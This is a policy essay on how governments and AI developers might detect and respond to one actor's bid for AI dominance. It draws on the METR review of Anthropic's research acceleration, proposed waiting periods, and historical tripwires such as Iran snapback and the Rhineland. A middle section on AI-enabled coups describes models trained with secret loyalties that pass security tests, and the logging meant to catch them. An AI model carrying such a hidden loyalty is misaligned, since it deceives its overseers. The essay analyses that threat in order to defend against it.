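In May 2025 Anthropic introduced tighter security and stricter controls on use for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without establishing that the model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction.

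Anthropic could act on doubt because it bore most of the burden of a false alarm. A boycott based on the same doubt would be much harder to organize, since the targeted company would deny the danger and governments that profited from its services would have an excuse to wait for proof.

This doubt increases as models improve. Most tests are easier than the ability they stand in for, so failing one is more informative than passing it. A model that can't answer basic chemistry questions is unlikely to help a weapons maker much, while one that answers them all may or may not. Easy tests can therefore show that a weak model is safe, but not how close a strong one is to the threshold.

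Harder tests do not stay hard for long. In July 2025, Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of that tier. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

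Suppose that in July 2025 governments had agreed to act if one holder's model ever led every rival by 20 points on this test. Once a rival scored 85 percent, nobody could have triggered the rule, since even a perfect score would be only 15 points ahead. A trigger set at a fixed score would also have failed, because several holders could have passed it within a few months of each other.

Tests of research ability have a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to include tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, to set lower and upper limits on the model's ability. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made the upper limit difficult to set. By November 2026, the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty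 et al., 2026).

Developers fall back on judgment when this happens. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

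Holders could ask for new tests as the old ones stop being useful. But for each new test, they would have to agree again on what score should trigger a response, and by then they could already see whose model was likely to reach it.

### Anthropic's crossing in November 2026

Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same risk report, which it had given to METR, Anthropic conceded that a factor above two overall "seems plausible" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

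A value of 1.97 is below the threshold and a value of 2 is on it, but the difference between them is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

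Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a broader METR investigation, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic for the analysis.

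It mainly measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose on an index that combines many tests. If the scores had been rising by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean they now rise by 19 points a year. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
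| METR's estimate from Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same estimate under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR considered two explanations for why the figure across all developers was lower. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Extra staff or chips could also raise the pace, so METR had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed about 80 percent, with substantial uncertainty. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

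Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models. A day earlier, the company had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging that the model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

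A good reason to count expectations is that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing and found that on November 2 Anthropic added an admission that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. If the holders want time to respond, they can't wait for evidence that arrives this late.

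But holders cannot observe each other's expectations. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. An aspirant could make the same forecasts and not disclose them, so a line based on expectations works only for holders that choose to report them.

METR's access did not fully solve this problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models.

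Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing what makes its research faster could speed up everyone's. It also complicates any tripwire based on research speed. Evidence that would convince rivals that a holder is pulling ahead may also help them catch up, so a cautious developer and an aspirant would both want to hide it. An inspector could see the evidence in confidence and publish only a verdict, as METR did, but rivals would then have to trust the inspector.

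*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of abilities rose steadily. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in the organization.

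The two companies may have been progressing differently, but they also measured progress with their own indexes, and both had to decide how much credit to give AI for a good result. Google's account became less clear in late November, when its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Governments comparing the two companies would need one inspector using the same method on both. Otherwise, they might respond to the company that was more willing to admit a speed-up.

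Outsiders reacted to METR's findings more than to the crossing itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her conclusion and urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. By early December, no rival or government appears to have publicly treated the crossing as a reason to act against Anthropic, and none had promised to.

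### A waiting period before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law under which a new AI capability would trigger a legal consequence. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

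Suppose a company finished such a model on March 1. It could keep using its older models for research, but it could not use the new one for research until some time in May. Evaluators would have those weeks to test the model, and governments would have time to confer. For a joint response, this delay may be the most useful part of the proposal, since it would give a slow coalition a chance to act before the model began to speed up the aspirant's research and compound its lead.

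The best open-weight model lagged by about 90 days in early December, so a leader that waited 90 days alone might lose much of its advantage. If all the leading companies waited, their order need not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as ruling out most such measures, except for evaluators inside the company, unless the whole industry adopts them. An American law would solve only part of this problem because it would not bind developers in China.

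Somebody would also have to decide whether a new model was "much stronger" than the last, which is hard with saturated tests. And the company would have to admit that the model existed. Evaluators inside the company could help with this, because they might notice a large training run or researchers using a new model.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that keep competitors out.

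The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new company can, and a government that can block training could use that power against a firm it dislikes. The charge is less plausible for the waiting period, because a wait before using a much stronger model would hold back the leading companies most, and Anthropic was one of them. Still, an aspirant could make the same accusation against almost any tripwire, because most of those with enough expertise to propose one are holders themselves.

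### Abilities that would warn of a seizure of power

Doubling the pace of research would help a holder trying to get ahead as well as one that only wanted to cure diseases. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, suggests more specific signs. It examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. This is a narrower problem than one holder dominating all the others, but a successful coup in a leading country could be a step toward that.

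Leaders who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check if leaders replaced people with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody at an AI company could also train systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Finally, a few people could keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense.

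Safety frameworks cover some of these abilities, but mostly because of what outsiders might do with them. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that companies' commitments already mentioned cyber offense and persuasion, though OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion the following year. A developer whose model reached a cyber offense threshold would typically act to keep criminals from using the model or stealing its weights. The developer's own executives could still use it, and better security would make their access more exclusive.

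Anthropic's framework comes closer to describing the danger of a bid for dominance. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as weapons, robotics and energy, where Anthropic warns that fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. For now, though, the company evaluates only AI research. It also recommends that companies at this threshold restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with their models, but this is one of the measures it won't commit to taking alone.

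The company plans to search its logs of AI development for suspicious conduct by staff and for training that departs from the published principles meant to shape its models. This might expose someone building a secret loyalty into a model. But the company would be monitoring itself, and its chief executive is one of the two people who make the final decision on its risk reports. The policy sets no threshold for strategic planning, and crossing any of its thresholds does not oblige a government or rival to act.

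A model's abilities are also weak evidence of its developer's intentions. If one company's model becomes superhuman at cyber offense in January and its rivals' models do by April, all of the companies will have crossed a line set at that ability. An aspirant to dominance would stand out by keeping the ability to itself or putting it to an alarming use. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several parties and have them audited for secret loyalties. Holders could base a line on those recommendations. For instance, a company would cross it by using a model above an agreed capability level for 30 days without admitting outside auditors.

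Some bids would not cross even this line. Karnofsky warned that if-then commitments suit risks from a few distinct catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents. An actor seeking dominance could admit the auditors, share the model with a few friendly governments and still extend its control over other countries' armies and ministries one contract at a time.

Auditors would also have to know that the model existed, and employees may be the best source of that information. Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and to protect those who report violations of its policy. A group planning to seize power would have to keep its model out of the reports or persuade at least 200 people not to disclose it.

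## Declaring a crossing and carrying out the response

Even if an employee comes forward and it becomes clear that a holder has crossed the agreed line, somebody still has to declare the crossing officially, and the other holders still have to do what they promised. To keep them from hesitating, an agreement could make the response follow automatically from the declaration. Governments have tried this with other kinds of events, but once they had no choice about whether to respond, they argued about whether the event had happened.

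### The American coup clause

Since the 1980s, American law has restricted aid to governments that come to power through a military coup. The current version, Section 7008 of the yearly foreign aid act, bars most State Department aid to a government if the military deposed the country's "duly elected" leader or played a decisive role in a coup that did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the law doesn't define "duly elected" and sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has taken place.

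On July 3, 2013, Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution, and installed an interim government. More than three weeks later, the State Department announced that it would not decide whether this was a coup. *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces the press briefing that followed. Spokeswoman Jen Psaki said, "We have determined we're not going to make a determination," and explained that the law did not require a formal finding and that making one was not in the national interest.

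The law had no waiver at the time. A critic writing for the Council on Foreign Relations disliked the law's rigidity but thought the administration should have asked Congress for an exception instead of ignoring the law. The administration held back four fighter jets that Egypt had already paid for, which showed that it could penalize Egypt without calling the event a coup. Starting with the 2014 budget, Congress allowed conditional aid to Egypt despite the coup clause.

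Officials have found other ways around the clause. When soldiers arrested the president of Honduras in 2009 and forced him into exile, the State Department called it a coup d'état but not a "military coup". After soldiers ousted Niger's president in 2010, the department suggested that he was no longer duly elected because he had unlawfully extended his own rule. In both cases it suspended aid anyway, but because it had not invoked the law, it could restart some programs when it chose.

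Niger had another coup on July 26, 2023. The United States paused nearly $200 million in aid ten days later, but did not declare a coup until October 10, 76 days after it happened. An American official quoted by The Hindu said the government had spent those two months exhausting every available way to preserve constitutional order.

*Impacts of Section 7008, the ‘Coup Restriction’, on U.S. Policy in Niger* (Harrison, 2023), written during the delay, offers another explanation for it. Once the restriction applies, full aid can resume only after a democratically elected government takes office, which may take years. The United States had about 1,100 troops in Niger and had spent more than $100 million on an air base there. Officials therefore had good reason not to declare a coup while it might still be reversed.

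Congress had tried to fix this in December 2022 by letting the secretary of state waive the restriction for individual programs. Congressional staff told Harrison that the change was meant partly to encourage officials to acknowledge coups. Officials still took more than two months to make the finding on Niger. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to help Gabon with maritime security.

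A harsh penalty that is hard to lift gives officials a reason not to declare the event that triggers it. If an AI agreement required every member to stop selling chips to a holder that crossed the line, governments with large chip exports would have a reason to dispute the count. The pause in aid to Niger was a better sign, since it came within ten days and without a formal finding. But holders waiting for a common signal might not recognize an informal step as that signal.

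### Sanctions that return by default

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United Nations lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Any party to the deal that thought Iran was seriously breaking it could notify the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That vote required at least nine of the fifteen members in favor and no veto by any of the five permanent members (RFE/RL, 2025).

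This rule, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China can normally protect Iran by vetoing a resolution that would impose sanctions. Under snapback, Iran's supporters needed to pass a resolution to prevent sanctions, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on August 28, 2025. They had to act before October 18, when the resolution containing the mechanism was due to expire. On September 19 the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favor, nine members voted against, and two abstained (Mishra, 2025).

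Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which Security Council Report describes in *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The Council rejected the proposal on September 26 by the same margin. According to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025), the sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. New York time the next day. They returned on schedule.

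The mechanism worked as its designers intended, in less than half the time the United States took in the case of Niger, but it did not end the argument. Iran International reported that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, objected that the three European countries had "grossly violated" the deal's procedure for disputes. In October, Russia and China joined Iran in telling the United Nations that the 2015 resolution had expired and that the European move was legally flawed. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the Europeans had been entitled to start the process, rather than what Iran had done.

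A similar dispute had arisen in 2020, when the United States tried to bring the sanctions back two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council treated the US notice as void because the United States was no longer a party.

An automatic rule can settle the official position, but governments still have to enforce it by stopping shipments and freezing accounts. If Russia and China consider the sanctions void, Iran can keep trading with two large partners. An AI agreement could copy the 30-day deadline and the reversed vote. But if the aspirant were American or Chinese, its own government would probably reject the result, and the aspirant would keep its chips.

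### The Rhineland in 1936

Sometimes everybody agrees that an actor has crossed the line, and nobody stops it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometers of its eastern bank. Germany voluntarily accepted this ban again in the Locarno treaty of 1925, in which Britain and Italy promised to help France and Belgium if Germany broke it.

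On March 7, 1936, about 20,000 German soldiers marched into the demilitarized Rhineland, and about 3,000 of them went on across the Rhine. Germany told the other governments the same morning. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, formally found a breach twelve days later, but no country sent troops.

France had the strongest reason to act, but its generals had no plan for a small operation. They overestimated the German force and told ministers that a serious response would require mobilizing the army. An election was weeks away, and the ministers did not want to call up hundreds of thousands of men without British support.

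France would not act alone, and Britain would not give it that support. Many people in Britain thought that Versailles had been too harsh and that German soldiers in German towns were not worth a war. Italy was no help either, because Britain and France had backed League sanctions against it for invading Ethiopia.

The Locarno treaty also left room for judgment. Even after a flagrant breach, a guarantor had to help only once it was satisfied that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. On the day German troops marched into the Rhineland, Hitler offered new non-aggression pacts and a German return to the League, so anyone who preferred to wait could say that there was something to negotiate.

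Historians still disagree about whether a French advance would have made the Germans withdraw. Germany later fortified the border, which made it harder for France to help its allies in eastern Europe.

| | Coup clause | Iran sanctions | Rhineland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could declare a crossing | The US government | Any party to the deal | The League, or each guarantor for itself if the breach was flagrant |
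| Deadline | None | 30 days | None |
| If nobody could agree | Aid continued | Sanctions returned | No response |
| Result | No finding on Egypt; 76 days for Niger | Sanctions returned on time, but Russia and China rejected them | Breach found in 12 days; no military response |

### When acting is worth the cost

The French ministers were weighing a large, immediate burden against a danger that still looked limited. An example with invented numbers shows why this can make a line hard to defend. Let *x* be the aspirant's share of all the power that matters in AI. Suppose that stopping the aspirant would spare the other holders 100*x*² in harm, so the danger grows faster than the share, and that their chance of stopping it is 1 − *x*. Acting is then worth 100*x*²(1 − *x*) to them on average.

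| Aspirant's share | Harm avoided if they stop it | Chance of stopping it | Average value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 40% | 16 | 60% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 67% | 44.4 | 33% | 14.8 |
| 80% | 64 | 20% | 12.8 |
| 90% | 81 | 10% | 8.1 |

The holders could probably stop a small aspirant but have little reason to, and they probably can't stop a very large one, though they have every reason to. If they would lose 10 by responding, a response is worthwhile only while the aspirant's share is between about 41 and 87 percent. If they would lose 14, the range shrinks to 57 to 75 percent. The value of acting peaks at about 14.8, when the share is two thirds, so the holders would never carry out a response that lost them more than that.

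A line at 30 percent would therefore be an empty threat if the holders lost 10 by responding, because acting at that point is worth only 6.3. A line can also be too high if the response is delayed. Suppose the aspirant gains three percentage points a month and the holders take four months to act. If the line is at 80 percent, the aspirant will have 92 percent by the time they respond, when acting is worth only 6.8. The highest line that would still work is 75 percent.

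A milder response can begin earlier, when there is less certainty that a line has been crossed. If it costs 3 units and is half as likely to work as the full response, it is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing is between 29 and 93 percent. France had no milder response ready when Germany remilitarized the Rhineland in 1936. An AI agreement could start with a freeze on new chip deliveries and keep the closing of cloud accounts for later.

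These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the holders count only the harm the aspirant could do with its present share. If they were certain that it would otherwise reach 100 percent, stopping it would avoid a harm of 100, and acting at 30 percent would be worth 70. So an early line may work if the holders believe that a crossing is one step in a bid for dominance. Many British people did not see Germany's 1936 move into the Rhineland that way, because to them it was only German soldiers entering German towns.

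The example also treats the holders as a single actor, but each will join only if it expects enough others to join.

### Small garrisons

France had no troops of its own in the Rhineland, but a garrison like the later one in West Berlin might not have been much of a deterrent. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that small garrisons deter much less than people think, partly because the soldiers' deaths may not anger the public enough to make a government fight.

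In October 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans. The public was not outraged, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led the United States to withdraw. Leaders can also talk the public out of demanding revenge, because much of that demand depends on how leaders describe the attack.

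Survey results are mixed. Michael Tomz asked people about a president who had threatened to push out an invader and then backed down. Respondents disapproved more when the invasion had killed 20 Americans. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the effect of garrisons more directly, in several hypothetical conflicts, and found a limited effect or none.

Reiter and Poast think larger forces deter attacks. North Korea did not invade the South in 1949, when a substantial American force was there, but it did in 1950, when only a small one remained. They also argue that a large enough British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany, though nobody can test that. They worry that more recent plans could also let an attacker win before help arrived. In a 2016 war game by the research organization RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in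 about 60 hours.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a dissertation from the University of Chicago, argues that even a small force constrains its government, because nationalism makes it hard to abandon soldiers under attack. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that American allies were better protected when more of America's military strength was on their own territory, and worse protected when more of it was nearby but outside their borders. That supports stationing troops on an ally's territory, but it doesn't show that a token force is enough.

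If Reiter and Poast are right, holders should worry more about whether they could carry out the response than about how solemnly they promise it. A ministry that runs on the aspirant's models can't join a boycott for long unless it has a replacement installed and tested. It could download an open-weight model in advance, though this would leave it a few months behind. A government could also issue chip export licenses that lapse every 90 days, so that officials would have to act publicly to keep supplying a holder that had crossed the line.

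### Deterrence by sabotage

Under the sabotage scheme described earlier, a capable state can act without waiting for the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed the scheme, has the attacks escalate from covert sabotage to physical strikes on data centers. As a last step, a state might threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target several chances to back down.

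Their clearest red line is fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems, which they call an intelligence recursion.

Critics object first that nobody would know exactly when a state had crossed this line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable line, a nuclear attack, while automation has no such moment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a model built to be good at ordinary programming will also be better at AI research, so a rival can approach the line without seeming to aim for it. METR had weeks of access inside Anthropic and still could not say precisely how much Anthropic's research had sped up, and a foreign spy agency would have far less information.

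Making the line more exact may not help. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that the researchers interviewed were divided on whether red lines for automated research would work. One saw an "inherent struggle", because the more concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people are worried about. Even supporters thought red lines would be difficult to put into practice.

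The other objection is that the line comes too late. MIRI argues that waiting until AI systems can do all the research leaves almost no margin for error, because the state might have a decisive weapon soon afterwards. It proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily. But such a line would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

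Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. If that is wrong, inspections could support an earlier line. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If two governments misunderstand each other, an early, limited act of sabotage can show that one of them has gone too far.

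This reply is fairly convincing when one state is deterring another, because the rival only has to fear that the line is close. It is much less convincing for a coalition, because sabotage that one government meant as a warning might look to its allies like an unprovoked attack.

The plan relies on inspections to show whether a state has crossed the line, and on the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't detect. The governments might avoid this problem by agreeing on inspections while neither is close to the line, but they would then need a reason other than the threat to agree.

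Sabotage might not achieve much in any case. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer can recover from a corrupted training run by returning to an earlier saved copy. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but did not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined aspirant would have to spend heavily to protect itself, and that its refusal to negotiate or allow inspections would reveal its intentions.

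*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why such a scheme can't work the way nuclear deterrence does. Suppose a state could win a prize *V* by destroying its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attack. The strike is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

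If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and more than 9,100 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make attacking a bad choice. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser has no such weapons left to use and can no longer threaten retaliation.

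Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme doesn't rest on retaliation. Rivals are supposed to disable the project before it succeeds, so it doesn't matter whether they could strike back later. That answers the objection, but it makes the scheme depend on rivals detecting the project in time to disable it.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney puts rough odds on the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent, well below the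 chance of any single step. These figures are one analyst's guesses.

### False alarms

A government that watches for a bid for dominance may also see one that isn't there. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), in which American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials could just as well miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, so counting chips would not have given much warning.

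False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the detection method is good. Suppose a government watches 1,000 AI projects, of which 20 are bids for dominance. Its method correctly flags 90 percent of the bids and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless projects. That produces 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so an alarm has a 27 percent chance of being right.

The government may attack anyway. If domination by a rival would do it 100 units of harm and an attack that always worked would do it 10, it would do best to attack whenever the chance of a real bid was above 10 percent. Nearly three quarters of its attacks would then hit harmless projects.

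Its rivals can do the same calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack on suspicion alone, and so considers attacking first. Each side also has a reason to hide its projects more carefully, which leaves the other with worse information.

If the government adds a second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will flag about 16 of the real bids and two or three of the harmless projects. The chance that a double alarm is right rises to 87 percent. The second check takes time, however, and requiring both alarms means the government misses 19 percent of real bids instead of 10. Two agencies that study the same satellite photographs are not independent checks, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

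The first alarm could therefore trigger only a demand for inspection, and a boycott or an attack could wait for the second. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several safeguards that would make this easier, including technology for verifying where chips are, AI-assisted inspections, and ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers. It also suggests building data centers far from cities, so that a mistaken attack on one is less likely to kill civilians and start a war.

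Delaney notes that people who favor this kind of deterrence might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disable it if necessary. This safeguard is harder to accept because weaker security would also help criminals and spies steal the models. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that AI will improve surveillance, which could help governments detect covert sabotage and make it increasingly impractical.

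### Pretexts

A government could also declare a crossing that it doesn't believe happened. When Hitler broke the Locarno treaty by sending troops into the Rhineland, his pretext was that France had already broken it through a new pact with the Soviet Union. In 2025, Russia accused the European countries of a milder abuse, misusing the Iran deal's procedure to get the result they wanted.

An AI tripwire would be tempting to misuse because the penalty falls on a competitor. If the second-largest holder could persuade the others that the largest had crossed the line, the others would cut off the largest holder's chips and the accuser would take the lead. Even if inspectors later cleared the accused holder, it might have lost six months. Inspections would also be tempting to misuse because, as Arnold warns, watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets.

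An agreement could remove some of these temptations. It could require the accuser to submit to the same audit as the accused, conducted by inspectors from countries without large AI companies. It could also make the first restrictions expire after a fixed number of days unless the inspectors confirmed the crossing, so a false accusation would gain the accuser little.

The number of accusers required to start the process also matters. Suppose there are ten holders, and each of the nine others has a 10 percent chance of making a false accusation against the leader in a given year. If one accusation is enough, there is a 61 percent chance that the process will start without good cause that year. If three are required, the chance falls to 5 percent. Requiring three would still catch most real crossings if each of the nine has a 50 percent chance of reporting one, because at least three would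 do so 91 percent of the time.

This works only if the accusers decide independently. Britain, France and Germany acted together over Iran, and three governments that always act together offer little more protection than one. An agreement would therefore have to require accusations from governments that don't usually take the same side. But if the leader were American or Chinese, governments friendly to it might then be able to block the process by staying silent.

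## Staying just below the line

An aspirant that stays below the line does not need friendly governments to block an accusation. It can copy states that have long taken territory in steps too small to be worth a response, and companies and finance ministries that stop just short of numerical limits.

### Salami tactics

In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, like slices of salami. *Salami Tactics* (2021), which studies territorial expansion, defines the tactic as repeatedly taking limited gains at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation.

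Suppose the other holders would lose 10 units by responding jointly, and that each of the aspirant's steps makes them lose 2. Responding to the first step would mean accepting a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 2, so they let it pass. The same is true of every later step. After six steps they have lost 12, which is more than they would have lost by responding, even though no single step was worth a response.

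The holders could instead declare a line on the running total, so that the sixth step triggers the response. Whether this threat is credible depends on how much the response can undo. If it can reverse all six steps, it saves the holders 12 and costs them 10, so the threat is credible. If the first five gains are permanent, it saves only 2, and the holders will respond only if failing to enforce the line would also lose them later protection worth at least 8. This would be the case if, for example, they thought that failing to enforce it would bring a 40 percent chance of ten more steps, through which they would lose 20.

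Many gains in AI are permanent. Closing an aspirant's cloud accounts takes away its rented chips, but not the models it has trained on them or what its researchers have learned. A line on the running total therefore depends heavily on what the holders expect to happen after it fails.

The aspirant will try to lower those expectations. *Salami Tactics* finds that the method is most attractive when retaliation would do serious harm, the gain is easy to take and hard to reverse, and more gains are within reach but the victim doesn't expect them. The last condition explains why expansionist governments like to describe each step as limited and legitimate, or as somebody else's doing. One of the article's cases is the American annexation of Florida. In 1810 American settlers in Spanish West Florida rebelled, and President Madison annexed much of the area. American troops took Mobile in 1813. Andrew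 Jackson invaded the rest of Florida in 1818, and Spain agreed the next year to give it up.

Schelling noted that an intruder can also test a commitment by trespassing and, if it meets resistance, claiming that the trespass was an accident. A company that ran a forbidden training job for a week and then blamed an engineer would learn, at little risk, how closely the others were watching.

### Where the slicing ends

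Giving way at each step can be reasonable even when the steps lead to ruin. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a territory. In every period, State 1 announces a new division, and State 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory forever. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much it held before its latest grab, because it has not yet had time to turn the new land into military strength.

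In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. State 1 then takes the same amount each period:

size of each slice = *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *c* is what a war costs State 2, and δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one.

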